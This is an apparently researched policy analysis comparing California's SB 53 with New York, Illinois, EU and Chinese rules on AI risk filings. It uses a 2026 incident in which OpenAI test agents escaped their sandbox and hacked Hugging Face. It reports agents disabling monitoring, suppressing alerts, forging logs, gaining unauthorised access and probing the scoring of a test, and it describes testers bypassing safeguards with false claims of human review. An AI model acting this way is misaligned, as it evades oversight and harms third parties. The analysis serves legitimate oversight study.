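If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only the reports from developers. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under that section if they don't.

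### What Cal OES may do with a summary

Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to one secure portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the law treats the two very differently once they are submitted.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but doesn't require anyone to read the summaries. The agency or the attorney general may send incident reports to other parts of government, but the clause that allows this doesn't cover summaries. The annual report to the legislature and governor also covers only incidents. Cal OES must set up a confidential way to submit summaries, limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and guard against leaks.

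If a summary alarms an official, she can question the developer, but SB 53 does not require the developer to answer or to hand over the full assessment. The law also does not let Cal OES order more tests, restrict the model's use, impose a fine or issue a formal finding as a bank examiner would. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and it is unclear whether Cal OES may show that office the summary. A court might decide that the attorney general's staff have a need to know, or the staff might obtain the summary through investigative powers in other laws.

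### How the assessments became private

California's first attempt at such a law was SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their advice.

The July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required a developer to publish any internal-use assessment on its website, on a schedule it set in advance, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The developer could have redacted the assessment on the same grounds that now apply to frameworks and release reports. Incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, and the theft of a model's weights would have counted as an incident even if it injured nobody.

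Amendments made on 5 September replaced publication with confidential summaries. A second analysis by the committee, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists this change among those made to answer the bill's opponents. The amendments also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the definition of an incident.

California's constitution required the legislature to give a reason for keeping these filings secret. The legislature said they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Even after the change, three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, called quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from Cal OES. They also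 thought the law should exempt trade secrets from disclosure altogether instead of making companies justify each redaction.

SB 53's findings support publication on the grounds that companies research the effects of their technology internally and that public trust would benefit from access to information about what frontier models can do. The governor's experts had cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer, as a reason to make companies' internal risk assessments public. The committee added that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, when no release report is due. That is a good reason for a company to tell someone about those risks, but it could do so in a confidential filing.

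The July text would already have let developers redact security flaws, so the danger of exposing them does not fully explain the amendment. Even a heavily redacted assessment might reveal to rivals that a company had a powerful unreleased model, and engineers might write less candidly for publication. Secrecy also spares the company embarrassment, which the redaction rules would not have done.

Anthropic, which supported the amended bill, argued that competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a common legal duty would remove the temptation. The argument is stronger for the published documents than for the quarterly summaries, because a developer can check how thorough a competitor's release reports are but cannot see how detailed its summaries are.

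### New York gives its regulator more room

John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The laws define catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly identical ways. They differ more in what officials can do with the filings.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act creates an office with power to make rules inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

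Developers must send this office internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it. New York's amended law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), also allows the office to share summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general, who has the power to sue.

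The office's annual report, which begins in 2028, can also cover more than California's. It must contain anonymised information about incidents. It must also include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, unless that would compromise trade secrets or security. The office can therefore use the report to publish general lessons from the summaries.

Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so they cannot postpone the deadline by delaying their final conclusion. New York and California have similar requirements for published frameworks and release reports, but only New York asks for a description "in detail" of how a developer handles each subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' documents as identical despite this difference.

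The amended text appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports filed under section 1421 from the state's public records law, but developers must file them under section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the law describes the filings as confidential. Reports that the office has passed to another agency have a separate exemption.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

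### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

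The auditor is an independent verifier, an outside body that reads unredacted safety evidence and reports on it to a regulator or the public. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read the material on site and take no copies.

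The audit covers the section of the law that requires developers to send internal-use summaries and bans misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare a summary with the assessment behind it, which is nobody's job in California. However, the audit tests compliance, and a developer can comply with a weak framework. The auditor must report material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe enough to use.

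Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a short summary and a redacted copy. The state emergency agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy. If they ask for the report itself, the law still allows the developer to redact it. State officials may therefore never read the full audit, even though the law exempts any unredacted copy from public records requests.

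Illinois also requires internal-use summaries and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. As in California, its provision on sharing reports with other parts of government covers incidents but not summaries. But the state requires both the emergency agency and the attorney general to protect internal-use reports, which implies that the attorney general may hold them.

### Europe's fuller private report

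CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign rules and finds broad agreement among governments but disputes over definitions and scope. Governments differ, for example, on the size of model they cover. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of such models.

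The Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) details how they can do so. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

A signatory sends its safety framework and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. It explains which risks the company examined, how it tested for them, what it did about them and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to.

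The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. Under SB 53, every large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but the state has no right to the full version.

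The code gives signatories between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its seriousness. They must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, whether or not it hurts anyone. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, and the EU's public records law has exceptions for commercial interests and public security.

The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

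The EU's rules are weaker on internal use. A company must file the model report when it puts a model on the market, and it is unclear how far the AI Act applies to a model that only the company's own staff use.

### China's public list

China's rules mainly cover what AI services tell the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and register the service with the authorities. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, requires the company to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

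The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a list of registered services and their providers but does not publish the self-assessments. Someone choosing a chatbot can find out whether it is registered but not whether it refused 95% of the forbidden questions or all of them. The measures do not apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they require no filings about internal use.

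| | What the public can read | What only officials receive | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frameworks and release reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, but the office may share summaries within government | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
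| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | As in California, plus redacted audits | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, for signatories of the code | A list of models, and summaries of frameworks and model reports in some cases | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | A list of registered services | Security self-assessments | Promptly, for illegal content | Set by other laws; officials can also suspend a service |

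### One finding in California and the EU

A hypothetical large frontier developer has signed the EU code and plans to release a model in both places on 1 June 2027. Its engineers already use the model to write software. On 11 January they discover that in about one long task in 200, the model switches off a program that records its actions, then fills the gap in the record with false entries. Nobody has been hurt, and the engineers disagree about how much it matters.

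In California the developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, and did so during ordinary work rather than a test, but it is unclear whether its behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer thinks it does, it must tell Cal OES by 26 January. Cal OES must review the report and may alert the governor or the federal government. The legislature would read an anonymised account of the incident, probably in the annual report for January 2028.

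If the developer decides the risk has not materially increased, it has no incident to report. The finding may then appear in its next internal-use summary, perhaps at the end of March, which Cal OES may not read. The public would learn of it on 1 June at the earliest, and only if the developer mentioned it in the release report. Other companies whose models might have the same fault would wait just as long to find out. An engineer responsible for managing such risks could go to the attorney general sooner if she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial, and SB 53 would protect her from retaliation.

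In the EU, the AI Office would already know about the model, because the developer had to notify the Commission when training passed 10^25 operations. The office would probably not receive an incident report, since the model had caused no serious harm and nobody had stolen its weights. It would get the model report by 1 June, two months after the California summary. The code tells signatories to assess loss of control, among other risks, so the finding belongs in that report, unredacted. Officials could then ask for the engineers' records, test the model themselves and require the developer to fix it. The public might later see a sentence or two about the finding in a summary.

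If the developer cancelled the release and kept the model for its own staff, it would not have to produce either the release report or the EU model report. The summaries it sent to California and the other states might then be the only account of the fault outside the company.

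## What the first year of AI filings has shown

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so Cal OES should have received several rounds of filings by mid-November. At that point, neither the agency nor any developer appeared to have said how many there were, when they arrived or what they contained, and no records request was known to have produced an answer. The public knows far more about a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although SB 53 apparently did not require anyone to report it.

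### What nobody outside can judge

Even the number of filings would be useful. If five large frontier developers filed internal-use summaries every three months, Cal OES would have received 15 by the end of September. If it had received only six, some companies might be late or might have chosen a slower schedule, as SB 53 allows. Publishing the total would not reveal any company's secrets. The law exempts the reports themselves from public records requests, but a request for the total alone might succeed.

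A count of incident reports would be harder to interpret. If Cal OES has received none, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or companies may be reading the definition narrowly or ignoring the law. If it has received ten, officials know about dangers that the public doesn't. The agency's first annual report, due in January 2027, should resolve some of this uncertainty, but it will not cover the summaries.

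Without the summaries, outsiders also cannot compare a company's predictions with what happened later. If OpenAI filed a summary in the spring that warned its agents could escape from a test, that would suggest the company had been candid and raise the question of what Cal OES did about it. A summary that called the tests secure would suggest that the company had misjudged the risk or played it down.

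*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law as a critical first step. It describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while government bodies check their claims. That description is too generous to the rules on summaries, since Cal OES has no right to see the assessment behind a summary. The report acknowledges that California still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and decide how to sort the information it gets. One of the researchers has since joined Cal OES.

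### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a testing environment cut off from the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

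Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had opened five customers' datasets, all of which seemed connected with hacking tests.

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own test. The company says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

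OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous attacker had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The attacker was a group of its own models, including one it had not released |
| 26 August | OpenAI | An internal research model with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible |
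| 26 August | METR | About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack |

Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The difference matters for designing a safer test, because hiding the answers would not remove the reason to look for the scoring method. An incident report to Cal OES would probably not have settled the question, since SB 53 requires only a short description.

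### Why the law apparently did not require a report

KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident supports this. No one has reported that a model's weights were stolen. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but that counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No one has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion.

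It is harder to rule out the one kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to avoid controls or monitoring. KQED reads the law's exception for tests as covering OpenAI's test, but a lawyer could argue that it does not apply because OpenAI designed the test to make its models hack, not to make them deceive the company. The lawyer would also have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than used a technical flaw it didn't know about, and that their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

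Even if OpenAI had owed California a report, it would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to file it. Counting from its announcement on 21 July, the deadline would have been 5 August, by which time its website already had a public account of the attack. OpenAI may have told California anyway, since a spokesperson said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

A later discovery seems closer to the definition. In early October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work and hid it from OpenAI, the company would have had to report it to Cal OES unless it judged that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. The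 public does not know what OpenAI decided or whether it filed a report.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the attack that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to Rijo's (2026) description of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control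 of AI agents*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta says the other targets included the software code library RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. He alleges that in another incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

He also describes how, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Better monitoring allowed OpenAI to detect this within minutes, when detection had previously taken days. But nothing stopped the training automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

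OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has found. He told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with its agents' behaviour. He said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

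Bonta gives a different account of that cooperation. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents only in general terms. His office has the number of incidents but says it lacks the details. The complaint does not specify whether OpenAI gave the number in response to a subpoena or in another exchange. Either way, Bonta attributes the number to an investigation in which he could compel answers, not to a routine filing.

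Bonta brought both claims under older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities he named, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count violations differently. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged violations. An order changing how OpenAI tests models could matter more to the company than the penalties.

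### What the figures of 80 and 27 count

Taken at face value, the two figures mean the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. But Bonta's office has described the larger figure in two ways. Its announcement called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as Rijo points out, while the complaint refers to more than 80 losses of control, only some of which Bonta describes as attacks on outsiders. If an agent reached the internet during a test and did nothing else, that might count as a loss of control, but few people would call it a cyberattack.

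The size of each incident also varies. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, yet Bonta counts the attack as one incident. OpenAI might have grouped several related escapes in a public report but listed them separately for the state. The gap between 27 and 80 would then overstate how much it had kept from the public. The gap could also understate this, because OpenAI supplied the larger figure and could count only the incidents it had noticed.

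Neither figure shows how often OpenAI loses control of its agents, because the number of tests is not public. Eighty escapes in 1,000 tests would be much more alarming than 80 in ten million. Other developers have not published comparable totals, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's record is unusually bad. A developer that watches its agents closely may look worse than one that doesn't because it detects more escapes, just as an airline may look worse when its pilots trust its reporting system and report more incidents.

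Still, definitions alone probably don't explain the gap. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state says its total exceeds both what OpenAI has disclosed and what outside researchers have found. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the date, a short description and the harm done for each case, even if it left out how the agents escaped.

### How long Australia may have waited

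Some of the alleged victims were governments. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One case involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The dates in the American accounts allow only a rough estimate of how long Australia waited for OpenAI to notify it. Bonta says OpenAI and others identified similar attacks, including some on foreign government health databases, after the attack on Hugging Face. If the Australian intrusion was one of them, OpenAI could not have warned Australia before mid-July, at least two weeks after the intrusion. Pusateri said around the beginning of October that the company had notified affected organisations. If Australia was among them, it waited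 between two weeks and four months.

Two weeks would already be a long time for a health agency, which may need to find out whose records an intruder saw, warn those people and close the security gap before someone else uses it. By then, logs that would help may have expired.

SB 53 would not have guaranteed a faster warning. It does not require a developer to tell the victim, and it does not list foreign governments among those with whom Cal OES may share a report. US federal officials could have warned the Australian government, but only if OpenAI had considered the incident reportable and Cal OES had chosen to share the report with them.

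Other companies have also taken months to disclose what their models did. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

### Europe's demands for information

The European Commission has stronger powers to request information than Cal OES. It issued binding requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. No result is publicly known.

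The Commission may therefore know things about AI incidents that Bonta does not, or it may have received the same kind of general answers he describes. Developers have more reason to answer the Commission fully, since they could face far larger fines. But confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to find out whether the threat of larger fines has worked. They will at least be able to see if the Commission eventually fines a company or restricts a model.

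### Who told the authorities what

Hugging Face gave the first warning of the July attack, and OpenAI's investigation followed. A victim has good reasons to look for an intruder and tell its customers, and it doesn't need the developer's permission. But victims can report only what happens on their own computers. When OpenAI's agents took over systems inside OpenAI, there was no outside victim to report it.

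Outside researchers added detail and found more cases. According to NPR, some discovered from traces on the internet that OpenAI's agents had been using websites and communicating with one another in ways the company had not intended. METR could explain more about the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI let it examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Researchers without such access would struggle to find an incident that left no public trace.

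The investigation gave California its best estimate of the scale of the problem. Nearly seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, and the state still lacked details of most of the incidents. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Officials elsewhere had even less information. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

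Filings could in principle cover incidents that victims and researchers cannot see, before anyone gets hurt. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether they have. Cal OES may already have descriptions of some of the 80 incidents, in an incident report or an internal-use summary. But Bonta's office would have had less need to ask OpenAI how many there were if it had been able to read a full account of them there.

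## Whether private filings can change what AI developers do

Even if Cal OES holds a candid account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their tests, someone has to respond to it before it can change what OpenAI does. The company's managers might respond when they approve the text. Officials might read it and ask questions, lawyers might use it in court, and legislators might hear about it and change the law. California and the EU differ in how far they allow each of these responses.

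| Route | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the assessment | A summary, usually every three months, which no executive has to sign | A full model report from companies that signed the code, which must also assign responsibility for risks |
| Officials' questions and orders | Cal OES can ask, but SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to answer | The Commission can demand documents, test a model and restrict it |
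| Liability for false statements | Up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Evidence in a later investigation | Possible, but it is unclear whether Cal OES may show summaries to the attorney general | The Commission has both the reports and the power to fine |
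| Briefing legislators | Covers reports of incidents and from employees, but not summaries | The AI Act does not require the Commission to pass model reports to the European Parliament |

Writing a summary might change a company's conduct even if no official reads it. A manager who has to approve a sentence about a model switching off its monitoring may ask why nobody has fixed the problem. But any fine under SB 53 falls on the company, not on the person who wrote the summary. Managers can also treat written criticism as a compliance exercise, as Silicon Valley Bank's directors often did with the criticism they received for years.

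The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 may be a more reliable way to reach a company's directors. The final text requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for employees who manage these risks. The company must send monthly updates to an employee who files a report, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer's doubts could therefore reach the board even if the summary left them out. The protections don't cover contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill, according to a legislative analysis.

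A developer can be held liable for a false statement only if someone discovers that it is false. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that enforcement of SB 53 will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and may therefore reach only fairly egregious cases. Journalists can't check a confidential summary for false statements because they can't read it.

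A summary could matter more after something has gone wrong. Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times reports. If OpenAI had warned Cal OES in the spring that its agents might escape, that filing would be strong evidence for his claim. SB 53 exempts summaries from public records requests but doesn't protect them from subpoenas, unlike the federal law that protects hospitals' analyses of errors. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to fix any danger it writes down, but also a reason not to write it down.

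Legislators will hear least about the summaries. From January 2027, the attorney general must send legislators an anonymised report on what employees have disclosed, and the state's technology department must advise them each year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Legislators could learn that three engineers reported a danger, but not what the engineers' employers had told Cal OES about it.

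### No penalty for an honest high risk

SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or violating its own safety framework. It doesn't penalize a developer for a high risk that the developer honestly reports. ARI points out that the law also doesn't require the developer to reduce that risk, even if the model is already in use.

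An honest summary could still get a company into trouble indirectly. Suppose its framework promises that staff will stop using any model that can disable its own monitoring. A summary admitting that a model has done this and that staff are still using it would document a violation. A company with a vague framework could make the same admission safely. SB 53 therefore makes honesty riskiest for the companies that have made the firmest promises. A company can also weaken its framework, though it must publish the change and its reasons.

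Companies may be more willing to report high risks because there is no penalty, by the same reasoning that Prescott applied to banks. But Cal OES, unlike bank examiners and the European Commission, can't make a company reduce the risk.

### The pressure from a filing

The pressure that a filing puts on a company is roughly

chance that an official reads it × chance that the official understands it × chance that the government then acts × cost of that action to the company

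The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. A hypothetical company expects to earn $10 million a day from a new model. It could make the model safer by delaying its release for 30 days, which would cost $300 million.

| | California, honest report of a high risk | California, misleading report | EU, report of a high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of understanding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
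| Chance of action | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of the action | $0 | $1 million | $600 million |
| Pressure | $0 | $25,000 | $48 million |
| Delay that this would pay for | None | Less than 4 minutes | Nearly 5 days |

In California, SB 53 gives officials no way to penalize a company for a risk it reports honestly, so however carefully they read the report, they put no pressure on the company to reduce that risk. The expected fine for misleading them is less than the model earns in four minutes. The EU figure assumes that an order restricting the model would cost the company $600 million. That would justify a few more days of testing but not the full month.

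Because the factors multiply, improving one achieves little if another is close to zero. Even if Cal OES read every summary, the pressure against misleading it would rise to only $50,000. For the EU to make the 30-day delay worthwhile, its three chances would have to be much higher, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Bank examiners probably come closer to these figures because they work inside the largest banks and can ask about anything they don't understand.

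SB 53's actual maximum fine is also small for the companies it covers. Even a company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine for one violation is always less than a day's revenue.

The formula leaves out a company's wish to avoid harm and its fear of paying damages to victims, either of which could matter far more than a fine. Some repairs are also cheap. If better monitoring cost $20,000, an expected penalty of just $25,000 would justify it.

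The attorney general can collect a fine only by suing, and lawsuits are public. If news of a lawsuit cost the company $200 million in business, its expected loss from a misleading confidential filing would rise from $25,000 to about $5 million, nearly all of it due to publicity.

Politics also affects how likely regulators are to act. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. That gives the state a reason to treat its AI companies leniently, though Bonta still sued the best known of them.

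### What government testers changed in private

The best evidence for private influence comes from 2025, when British and American government testers found faults in AI products and the companies fixed them before the public knew. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The testers first thought attackers could not exploit these flaws, but then found a way to combine them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

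The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent months trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. Testers got past an early version of Anthropic's filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that the company redesigned the safeguard instead of patching it.

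Both government bodies achieved this through direct testing, not by receiving a document. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their usual guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. Anthropic let testers see its filters' scores during testing and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. Because the testers had carried out the attacks themselves, they did not have to work out what a company meant by "areas for further work".

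The testers and the companies also wanted the same thing. Customers don't want attackers to take over their accounts, and many of the repairs were quick. Neither company describes testers persuading it to delay or cancel a model. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in describing successes. The AI Security Institute confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had deep access, but it leaves the findings to the companies' posts.

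This influence depends on access that a developer can withdraw. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI may still test the model later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

Testing is also voluntary in the United States. A presidential order in June 2026 created a 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine powerful models before release, but gave them no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

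CAISI has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Private testing could continue to improve models, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

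### What public scrutiny has achieved

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on users. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, in May 2024. Much of the rise came from new information that companies gave the researchers for the second edition, covering about 17 indicators per company on average. This suggests that a public ranking can lead companies to disclose facts they had kept private.

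In the third edition of the index, published in December 2025, the average score fell to 40, though it is not strictly comparable with earlier averages because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of the leading developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. The index measures what companies disclose, so a careless developer could score well by describing its practices in detail.

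Outsiders have been quick to notice missing safety reports. In 2025, TechCrunch and other outlets reported that Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and that xAI had released Grok 4 without one. Google published its report about three weeks after release, and xAI about six weeks after. Both may have planned to publish anyway. OpenAI issued no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. The criticism may have led companies to publish sooner, but there is no sign that it changed the models.

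Still, critics could complain only because they knew that a model had been released without a report. If a developer failed to send Cal OES a summary, nobody outside the agency and the company would know.

Publicity has not stopped companies from weakening their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. It made the change openly, was criticized, and kept the new policy. Customers and legislators could at least compare the two versions. If the pledge had been in a confidential filing, Anthropic could have dropped it without defending the decision in public.

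### What changed after the attack on Hugging Face

After the July attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also began connecting some security alerts to limited automatic responses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Axios reported that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It paused training of its most capable models again in September. Anthropic also paused some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities after they reached real systems.

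Publicity may have had little to do with these changes. OpenAI's agents had broken into parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, so the company had good reason to act even if nobody else found out. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an agent's escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed government websites. In both accounts, a dangerous event and public attention came close together, so one can't tell from the dates whether the danger or the publicity mattered more.

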